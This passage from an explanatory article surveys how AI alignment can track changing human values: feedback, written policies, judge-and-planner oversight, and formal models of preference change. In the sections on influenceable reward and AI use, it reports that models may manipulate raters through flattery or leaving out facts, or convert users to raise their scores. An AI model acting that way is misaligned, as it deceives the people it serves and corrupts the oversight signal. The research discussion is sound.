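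Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations and obtained follow-up judgments for 71 of them. Trust and relevance ratings changed most, and trust usually fell when it changed. The change in trust was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the evidence is weak because there were only eight participants and they rated several qualities. Participants mostly said they revised their ratings because of what they found when they checked an answer or looked again at their options.

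Usually what people know has changed, while their goals may well have stayed the same. A company would still want to correct the labels, since people who learn that an answer was wrong no longer prefer it. But waiting for later judgments makes the pipeline lag longer, and a related email doesn't prove that the user acted on the chatbot's advice. BITE also only collects the judgments, so a developer would still have to turn them into training data and decide whether the first or second rating should count.

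### Putting goals in a written policy

A written policy states a rule, whereas feedback only shows what people prefer. A developer can use the policy in training or while the model is running.

Anthropic's constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, is the best-known method for training on a written policy. A model criticizes and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles, and developers train it on the improved answers. A model then compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and these comparisons replace human harmlessness labels. Editing the list doesn't affect a model already in use, so the developer has to generate new answers and comparisons and train again, but this mostly takes computing time rather than annotators' time.

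Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, trains reasoning models to recall OpenAI's safety rules and think about how they apply to a request, so the prompt does not need to include the full rules. If OpenAI edited a rule, a model trained this way would presumably keep recalling the old version until it was retrained.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in October 2025, take a policy as input at run time. A company supplies its own policy with a piece of content, and the model reasons about whether the content complies. If the company edits the policy, the next verdict uses the new text. The edit requires no new labels or training, but people still have to write it and check that the model interprets it correctly.

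But a model that checks content can only accept or reject an answer. Under the new guideline, it might correctly reject a chatbot's refusal to help an anxious user, only for the chatbot to write another refusal. The company could also put the guideline in the chatbot's prompt. This may be enough when the rule is explicit, but the experiments with group chats described earlier suggest that models can keep some habits when the signals around them call for something else. If the chatbot has never learned to write good coping advice, it may also need new demonstration answers.

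### What an edit can express

Some changes in values are easier to write down than others. *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways people who share a value can still want different things. The table applies this distinction to a hate speech policy.

| What differs | Example | Edit needed |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation of the value | Whether blaming immigrants for every problem is hate speech or a political opinion | A new definition |
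| Means of putting it into practice | Hate can take the form of a racial slur or a polite remark that some people don't belong | More examples, with no natural end to the list |
| Priority over other values | How much free speech matters when it conflicts with preventing hate speech | A new ranking |

A new ranking may take only a sentence to write, but a list of examples is never complete because people will keep finding new ways to express hostility. Arzberger and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can fix the exact meaning of a value before a situation arises. They recommend richer instructions that can express several interpretations, and ways for a system to adapt to its users' situation. Their paper is an argument with no experiment. They probably expect too much of written rules, since a policy can be useful without covering every case as long as people keep revising it.

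They also warn that alignment can give a small group the power to set values for everyone, whether that group is the annotators or the people who write their instructions. A written policy moves more of this power to the people who write it. Outsiders can read and criticize the policy more easily than 100,000 labels, but it may not reflect a change in public opinion that its writers haven't noticed or don't share.

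### How well models follow an edited policy

Overall accuracy is a poor test of whether a model follows a policy edit. Suppose a company checks 10,000 requests, and its edit changes the right verdict on 200 of them. A model that still applied the old policy perfectly would be right 98% of the time but wrong on all 200 of those requests. The company therefore needs one test of cases where the verdict should change and another of similar cases where it should stay the same.

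The moderation experiment by Zhang, Peng and Loftin, described in the discussion of AI judges, comes close to the first of these tests. When two written criteria required different verdicts on the same text, both verdicts were right in only 53% of cases, even in the best result. An edit is similar, because the model has to give one verdict under the old wording and the opposite verdict under the new wording. A company therefore shouldn't assume that a clear edit will work.

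Testing an edit still takes much less human work than relabelling a dataset. At $1 per label and three labels per case, it would cost $1,200 to label 200 cases where the model's answer should change and 200 where it should not. If the model got half of either group right, the margin of error for that group would be about seven percentage points. The company could run the test again whenever it replaced the model.

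### Updating a judge that guides a stronger model

Feedback and written policies both need a person or model that can tell whether an answer is good. This is difficult to provide when a task is too hard for annotators. Someone who can compare two replies to an anxious user may be unable to compare two 500-page plans for a hospital system, however much the developer pays. Researchers call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight.

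One proposed solution, recursive reward modelling, uses already-aligned AI systems to help align stronger ones. In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) object that people no longer take part once this process passes human ability, so they have no obvious way to introduce later changes in their values. They propose a training method that gives people a way to do so. It uses a planner model, which may be more capable than any person, and a judge model with roughly human abilities.

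1. People align the judge on tasks they can evaluate themselves, using a method such as RLHF.
2. The planner receives a hard task and divides it into smaller ones.
3. The judge solves each small task and scores the solution.
4. The planner combines the solutions into a complete answer.
5. A separate program checks whether the complete answer is correct.
6. Reinforcement learning adjusts the planner, using the correctness score plus the judge's scores.

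The developer repeats the whole process regularly. When human values change, people update the judge, and the planner learns from the judge's new scores. Mai and colleagues say this avoids complete retraining. It should certainly reduce the number of human labels, because people only have to label ordinary tasks. But the planner still needs more training after each update, which adds to the delay from updating the judge.

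### When good parts make a bad whole

In one example, an assistant has to book a restaurant for a group. The planner divides the job into three parts: asking a guest which restaurants they like, finding a restaurant that everyone likes, and booking a table. The judge finds nothing wrong with any of them.

In a sensible plan, the host asks all the guests which restaurants they like, finds one they have in common and books one table. In a bad plan, the host books a table at every restaurant a guest likes as soon as that guest answers, and looks for one that suits everybody only after asking them all. With six guests who each name three restaurants, the host makes 18 bookings. The correctness check may not catch this either, because if the guests have a restaurant in common, the group still ends up with a table there.

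The method therefore depends on what Mai and colleagues call part-to-complete generalization. They hope that a planner rewarded for acceptable parts will learn what people intended and combine those parts acceptably. They compare this with earlier findings that a strong model trained by a weaker one can learn some of the intended behaviour beyond the weaker model's ability. They expect the assumption to hold to some extent but say it needs testing.

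The assumption is especially doubtful when the change in values concerns how tasks combine. Suppose people decide that an assistant should no longer build profiles of private individuals. Looking up someone's employer, finding a photograph and checking the opening hours of a gym may each be harmless, but together they show where to find a particular person. A judge that sees each task separately can't detect this, even if it has learned the new rule perfectly.

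The reward may also encourage a planner to divide tasks into too many parts. The algorithm adds up the judge's scores for all the parts, so if good solutions get positive scores, 30 trivial parts could get a higher total than three useful ones. Averaging the scores would remove that incentive. The judge also scores its own solutions, so it may repeat the same misunderstanding when scoring them.

Mai and colleagues suggest several ways to make bad combinations less likely. Developers could restrict how the planner combines parts, for instance by forbidding one loop inside another, which would have blocked the bad restaurant plan. They could also train the planner to create parts of about human difficulty, because very simple parts leave more of the important decisions to how they are combined. Finally, the planner could write a summary of the complete solution for the judge, which would help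 with the profiling example only if the summary was honest and mentioned the detail that mattered.

To test the idea, they propose giving a model tasks that experts understand, letting non-experts judge only the parts, and then having experts check the complete solutions. They report no experiments, so the method remains a research plan. It assumes that the judge is well aligned to begin with and that a program can check whether the final answer is correct. The second assumption is reasonable for much of mathematics and programming but not for advice to an anxious person.

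### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ most in how a change reaches the model.

| | Recent feedback | Written policy | Updated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast for a small selection system; otherwise depends on new labels and training | Immediate at run time; slower if the policy works through training | Slow, because the judge and then the stronger model need training |
| Main cost | A continuing supply of judgments | Writing, testing and revising the text | Labels on ordinary tasks, plus repeated training of a large model |
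| Changes it catches | Gradual or unannounced changes that appear in feedback | Changes that people have noticed and can put into words | Changes that a judge can recognize in small parts of a task |
| Typical failure | It mistakes noise for drift, or old labels hold the model back | The text is vague, or the model follows old habits | Acceptable parts form an unacceptable whole |
| Evidence | Gains in simulations | Models follow some explicit changes but fail many tests | No experiments yet |

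For a deliberate change, such as the new guideline on anxious users, a written policy is the obvious place to start, because the company already knows what has changed and doesn't need to wait for feedback. The company can put the new rule in the prompt the same day, test it on a few hundred cases and use the failures to decide whether the model needs more training.

Recent feedback is more useful when the company doesn't know that anything has changed. If users gradually start finding breathing exercises patronizing, their ratings may show this months before anyone thinks of revising the guideline. People can then confirm the pattern before adding it to the policy, which reduces the risk of training the model on a brief fluctuation in the ratings.

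For tasks that people can judge directly, a separate judge and planner add expense and another possible source of error. They are worth considering when nobody can reliably evaluate the complete result. The judge still needs recent labels or a revised policy to stay current, so a change in human goals that appears in neither will not reach the stronger model.

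## Which changes in human goals a model should follow

Even if relabelling were free and instant, a developer would still have to decide whose judgment the new labels should record, and from what point in time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and order her fast food. Both instructions are clear, and she gave the first to guard against requests like the second.

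### Whose judgment could count

Two invented cases help compare the options. Last year Mira thought a chatbot should not advise anxious users, because breathing exercises might harm them. She has since read a careful trial that found almost no harm, and she now prefers the advice. Tom used to think a chatbot should refer people in crisis to a professional. He has since spent most evenings with a companion chatbot that flatters him and disparages therapists, and he now marks referrals as bad answers.

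| Whose judgment counts | Mira, who learned something | Tom, whom a chatbot manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| The person now | Follows her new view | Follows his new view |
| The person last year | Ignores what she learned | Keeps his old view |
| The person after reflection | Probably follows her new view | Probably returns to his old view |
| A weighting of past, present and future selves | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights in the same way |

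Present wishes are the easiest to measure because a developer can ask people what they want. Fatigue is a fairly small problem for this approach, since a developer can ask again the next morning if an annotator picks the shorter answer at the end of a long shift. But asking again after a night's sleep won't help if months of flattery have changed what the annotator wants.

Reflection gives the best results in theory. Tom might well change his mind after time away from the chatbot and a few conversations with people whom therapy had helped. But nobody can observe what he would conclude, so the developer has to either guess or arrange for him to reflect, which means choosing what Tom reads and whom he meets. The best-known proposal of this kind for AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, from 2004, which aims roughly at what people would want if they knew more and had thought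 for longer.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), doesn't let any single moment decide. As Tomašev and colleagues summarize his Aggregate Utility Solution, a person whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of the values of their past, present and expected future selves. In its simplest form,

$$U(x) = \sum_t w_t\, u_t(x)$$

where $u_t(x)$ is how much the self at time $t$ values option $x$, and the weights $w_t$ add up to one.

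Suppose Mira rated the coping advice at −5 last year, rates it at +5 now, and expects to rate it at +5 next year. With equal weights, the weighted average is about +1.7, so the model should give the advice. If last year's self gets 60% of the weight and the other two get 20% each, the average is −1 and the model should refuse. Suppose Tom's ratings of an answer without a referral are also −5, +5 and +5. Any weights that depend only on dates will give him the same result as Mira. A developer could give less weight to Tom's present self because a chatbot shaped it, but that requires a separate judgment about which changes are legitimate.

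One rough test of whether a change is legitimate is to tell people how their view changed and ask whether they still hold it. Mira would presumably keep her new view if reminded that a trial had persuaded her. A tired annotator would probably withdraw the hasty label. Tom might be embarrassed to learn that the chatbot's makers had designed it to keep him talking, or he might defend it. The test can therefore fail where manipulation has worked best.

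### A model of people whom AI can change

When an AI system chooses for Pettigrew's future selves, there is a further problem, because the system may influence what those selves want. Carroll and colleagues have studied this formally, starting from the Markov decision process, the standard description of a task in reinforcement learning. It consists of the possible situations, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and a reward function that scores each step.

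In their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, the score also depends on the person's cognitive state $\theta$. This covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges. The AI system's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the situation. Over $H$ steps, the total score is

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the situation and $a_t$ the action at step $t$. Standard methods leave out $\theta$, as if a person's judgment never changed. Once it is in the formula, the designer has to decide which $\theta$ does the scoring.

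In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his original state. The original Bob scores being shown the theories at −100, while the converted Bob scores it at +100. Doing nothing is assumed to score 0.

- If Bob's state at each moment does the scoring, converting him costs 100 at the first step and gains 100 at every later one. The total is $100(H-2)$, so conversion pays off from the third step.
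- If Bob's final state does the scoring, conversion pays off in a single step, because the converted Bob approves of it.
- If Bob's initial state does the scoring, the system leaves the original Bob alone. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the scoring was fixed, the system keeps him one, and it converts him again if he ever changes his mind.

Carroll and colleagues point out that periodically retraining the reward model may not free Bob, because once converted, he will again ask for conspiracy theories. Re-annotation could therefore fail to help him even though the new labels would be accurate and up to date.

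They compare eight notions of alignment in all.

| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It can pay to change people so that they give higher scores later |
| Final reward | The person at the end | It ignores any objections from earlier selves |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in early goals |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | It can't help people improve on that path, and may still reward influence |
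| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with any influence forbidden | Doing nothing is often the only option left |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Some influence pays off at once, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One evaluation chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach | Doing nothing is often the only option left |

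Scoring by a fixed judgment doesn't guarantee that the system will leave the person alone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet, and he then hates it. The system keeps encouraging him because it still scores outcomes by his earlier ambition. The same thing can happen with initial reward, natural shifts reward or privileged reward.

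Looking less far ahead is only a partial remedy. It rules out slow manipulation, but clickbait works immediately, and the loss of trust it causes shows up only over a longer period. Looking further ahead has its own risk. Carroll and colleagues consider simple cases in which the system can change the person once and can't change them back. They prove that if the changed person would give higher average scores in the long run, a system that maximizes real-time reward over a long enough period will always make the change.

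ParetoUD, one of the paper's proposals, accepts a way of behaving only if the person would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing, in every state they could reach. Among the acceptable options, it picks one for which no alternative would be rated higher in one state without being rated lower in another. This rules out converting Bob, but it can also rule out helping Mira. If she could return to her old beliefs, and in that state would rate coping advice as worse than no answer, the system can't give her that advice.

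The eight notions fail for the same reason. A system that is allowed to influence people needs a way to tell good influence from bad. Forbidding all influence would also prevent the system from teaching people anything. The numbers alone aren't enough to distinguish good influence from bad. Suppose a child hates the first piano lesson (−100) and loves every later one (+100). The sums are the same as Bob's, but many parents would insist on the first lesson.

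The examples show that each notion can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. The eight notions don't cover every possibility, and Carroll and colleagues conclude only that a straightforward solution may not exist. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another without a theory of changing selves. Some of the difficulty comes from using $\theta$ to represent both beliefs and values. A method that could separate the two would handle Mira's case easily, since only her beliefs changed, but it would still need a way to handle Alice's.

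### When AI use changes later labels

Current training methods already give models some incentive to influence the people who judge them. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to final reward, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. A model can therefore score higher by flattering annotators, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward facts. Influence on users can also affect training, though less directly, when developers train on data from those users.

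In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses the term "performative target shift" for when a system's actions change the values against which people later judge it. This can happen without any manipulation. The forum post *AI models inherently alter “human values”* gives the example of Gail, who has a casual interest in archery and likes ukulele covers of game music. YouTube recommends good videos on both. Three months later, Gail is training for an archery tournament and finds the ukulele grating. The recommendations fitted Gail's initial interests, and following them changed those interests.

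A small influence can add up over several rounds of labelling. Suppose 52% of people think a chatbot should refuse to advise anxious users, so the developer trains it to refuse. If using the chatbot wins over a tenth of the remaining opponents each round, support for refusing rises to 57% after one round and 65% after three. If support had started at 48%, the developer would have trained the model to give advice, and the same influence would have reduced support for refusing to 35% after three rounds. Two populations that started four percentage points apart would end up 30 points apart. In both, each new round of labels would seem to confirm that the developer chose correctly.

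The tenth is invented, but AI systems do shift opinions. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) asked 4,088 Americans to rate policy proposals before and after a conversation with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. About three quarters of them, chosen at random, discussed the proposals, and the rest talked to the model about travel. The discussions lasted ten minutes on average.

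On a scale from 0 to 10, ratings in the discussion group moved by an average of 0.94 points on questions about US politics and 1.30 points on questions about how chatbots should behave. About 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views. The averages include movement in either direction and don't subtract the movement in the travel group, so they reflect some of the ordinary inconsistency that Keswani and colleagues found in repeated answers. The effect of the discussion was therefore smaller than these averages, although the two groups differed significantly. Hewitt and colleagues describe the shifts as modest next to those in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), where researchers instructed models to persuade people.

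The questions about chatbots are especially relevant. One asked whether chatbots should be predictable and inoffensive by default, a matter a company might well settle in a guideline. People who help write or apply that guideline may already have discussed such questions with a chatbot. The six models had very similar effects, so comparing the users of different companies' products might not reveal their influence.

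Much of this influence may be welcome. Hewitt and colleagues compared it with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses an issue in small groups and questions experts. After participants talked to a model, their average opinions tended to move in the same direction as in earlier polls on the same proposals. The travel group showed no such pattern. This suggests that many participants were more like Mira than Tom. But the polls had brought Republicans and Democrats closer together, and the conversations with models did not. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell people what they want to hear, though they didn't test this.

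Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues that provides an even clearer case of welcome influence. Short conversations with an AI system weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is the reverse of Bob's example, and a rule against all AI influence would forbid such conversations.

AI can also change what people write without changing what they think. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults gave their views on political propositions. An AI model then wrote a paragraph from each person's rating, notes or own text, and the researchers asked participants to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Participants edited only 23% of the time, and most changes were minor. Perhaps the paragraphs were usually accurate, but people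 may also have accepted opinions that weren't quite theirs. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat (2026) studied 1,291 sessions of writing with AI and interviewed 19 people about the experience. The writers felt in full control and did not notice the AI's influence.

Language models may influence people towards caution. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote essays on whether money buys happiness. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among those who relied heavily on a language model than among those who had no access to one.

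This is probably a bigger risk with demonstration answers than with preference pairs, because demonstrations had more effect on models' stances in the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues. If annotators draft the demonstrations with last year's model, the new model could learn the old one's caution from text that the developer has recorded as human. The developer could have a random group of annotators work without AI for a few weeks and compare their answers with everyone else's. This would detect the effect of drafting with AI, but not opinions that the annotators had already picked up from it.

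### Should some commitments be hard to change?

One response is to make a model's most important commitments hard to change. If a model follows every change in what people want, anyone who can change people's wishes, including the model's developer, can also change the model. People also deliberately limit their own future choices, as Alice did. Some rules matter most when opinion turns against them. For example, a rule against helping users harass a minority does little good if it stops applying as soon as the minority becomes unpopular.

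Critics reply that a fixed target causes value lock-in. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns what he wants while he still believes in some unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot keeps encouraging them, although he might otherwise have come to question them. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences transform what a person cares about. Nobody can fully judge such a change in advance, so holding people to their current values may block it. Lock-in can also affect a whole society. Assistants that held Americans to the majority view of interracial marriage in 1958 would have worked against the change that Gallup's polls later recorded.

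That example is persuasive partly because we know how opinion changed and approve of the result. People in 1958 could not have known which of their values later generations would reject, and opinion can change for the worse. But this uncertainty is also a reason not to freeze values permanently, since a permanent mistake does more harm than one that is corrected slowly.

Hardly anyone wants a model to keep every rule forever or to adopt each new majority view overnight. The disagreement is mostly about how much time and agreement a change should need, and the answer can differ from rule to rule. A company can easily reverse a rule about the length of answers, so it can base that rule on users' current preferences. Changing a rule against helping someone stalk a former partner should take much more than a recent shift in the labels.

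### Governing how values form

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that choosing between old and new values ignores how people come to have them. In their view, preferences have several layers, from momentary wants to lasting values. All of these change, and people form them partly by using tools such as AI. They conclude that AI can't avoid influencing preferences and that alignment should govern this influence. They criticize ParetoUD because it would often recommend doing nothing.

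In their proposal, a system tries to improve a person's well-being within five limits:

- **Inner coherence:** it shouldn't set people's short-term wants against their deeper commitments.
- **Reflective endorsement:** people should still approve of what happened when they look back on it.
- **Bounded influence:** it should not change people too much or too quickly.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not make their factual mistakes worse.
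- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** when it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

Combining the limits works better than relying on any one of them. Tom might approve of the companion chatbot when he looks back, so reflective endorsement wouldn't protect him. Bounded influence might protect him, and epistemic integrity would too if the chatbot's claims about therapists are false.

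Bounded influence is the most developed of the five. It compares a person's expected preferences $\theta_t$ under the system's way of behaving, $\pi$, with those under a baseline $\pi_0$, such as minimal intervention or, for education, a human tutor:

$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_t \le B, \qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max}$$

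Here $d$ measures the distance between the two sets of preferences, $B$ is a total budget for influence, and $\delta_{\max}$ is meant to limit its speed.

As written, the formula applies the limit $\delta_{\max}$ to how far the person is from the baseline at any moment, not to how fast they got there, and its sum counts a lasting change again at every step. Suppose the budget is 5, and learning about the trial from an assistant permanently shifts Mira's preferences by 0.5. After ten steps the budget is used up, although the assistant influenced her only once and told her the truth. A better rule might count each change once and exempt changes that come from accurate information.

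Kanwal and Tran present the mathematics as a sketch and report no experiments. They leave open how to measure preferences, how large the budget should be and which baseline to use. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention works badly when people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, because helping them may require influencing them. Designers who use the proposal must therefore still decide which changes are good, and must state those decisions openly.

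### Who should approve a new guideline, and how often

None of these positions includes a procedure for approving annotation guidelines. The table gives what each one seems to imply.

| Position | Who should approve | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Follow people's present wishes | A representative sample of current users | Whenever their views change, perhaps monthly |
| Make some commitments hard to change | A body independent of the product team, by a large majority | Rarely, with a second vote some months later |
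| Avoid value lock-in | A changing group that includes people who had no say in the old rules | On a fixed schedule, with old rules lapsing unless the group renews them |
| Govern how values form | People who can see evidence of how the system influences its users | More often for systems with more influence |

Großmann also discusses Gabriel and Keeling's (2025) proposal to align AI with principles that come from a fair process instead of with a fixed set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that somebody still has to define a fair process. That is true, but people who disagree about when a chatbot should refuse may still agree on how to decide.

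Deliberative polls are one such process. In one of them, the 2023 Meta Community Forum, 393 Americans deliberated about how chatbots should behave. A similar panel could look at why opinions had changed as well as how much, which would help it tell Mira's case from Tom's. One weakness is that experts choose the briefing material, and another is that panel members may have picked up some of their views from chatbots. The results also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left immigration out of their study because the relevant information had changed within a few years of the last poll.

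A panel would be too slow to approve every edit, and many edits don't need its approval. When new evidence changes how to reach an agreed goal, as the trial did for Mira, staff could approve the new guideline within days and publish the evidence. If a rule needs an urgent fix, they could adopt a temporary version that expires unless the panel confirms it. A change in priorities, such as giving users' independence more weight than their safety, could wait for the panel's yearly meeting and a second vote a few months later. The delay would keep brief swings in opinion from changing the guidelines, but it wouldn't prevent slow manipulation.

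A company that wanted to avoid the panel could present a change in priorities as a response to new evidence. The panel should therefore be able to review the quick approvals and reverse them.
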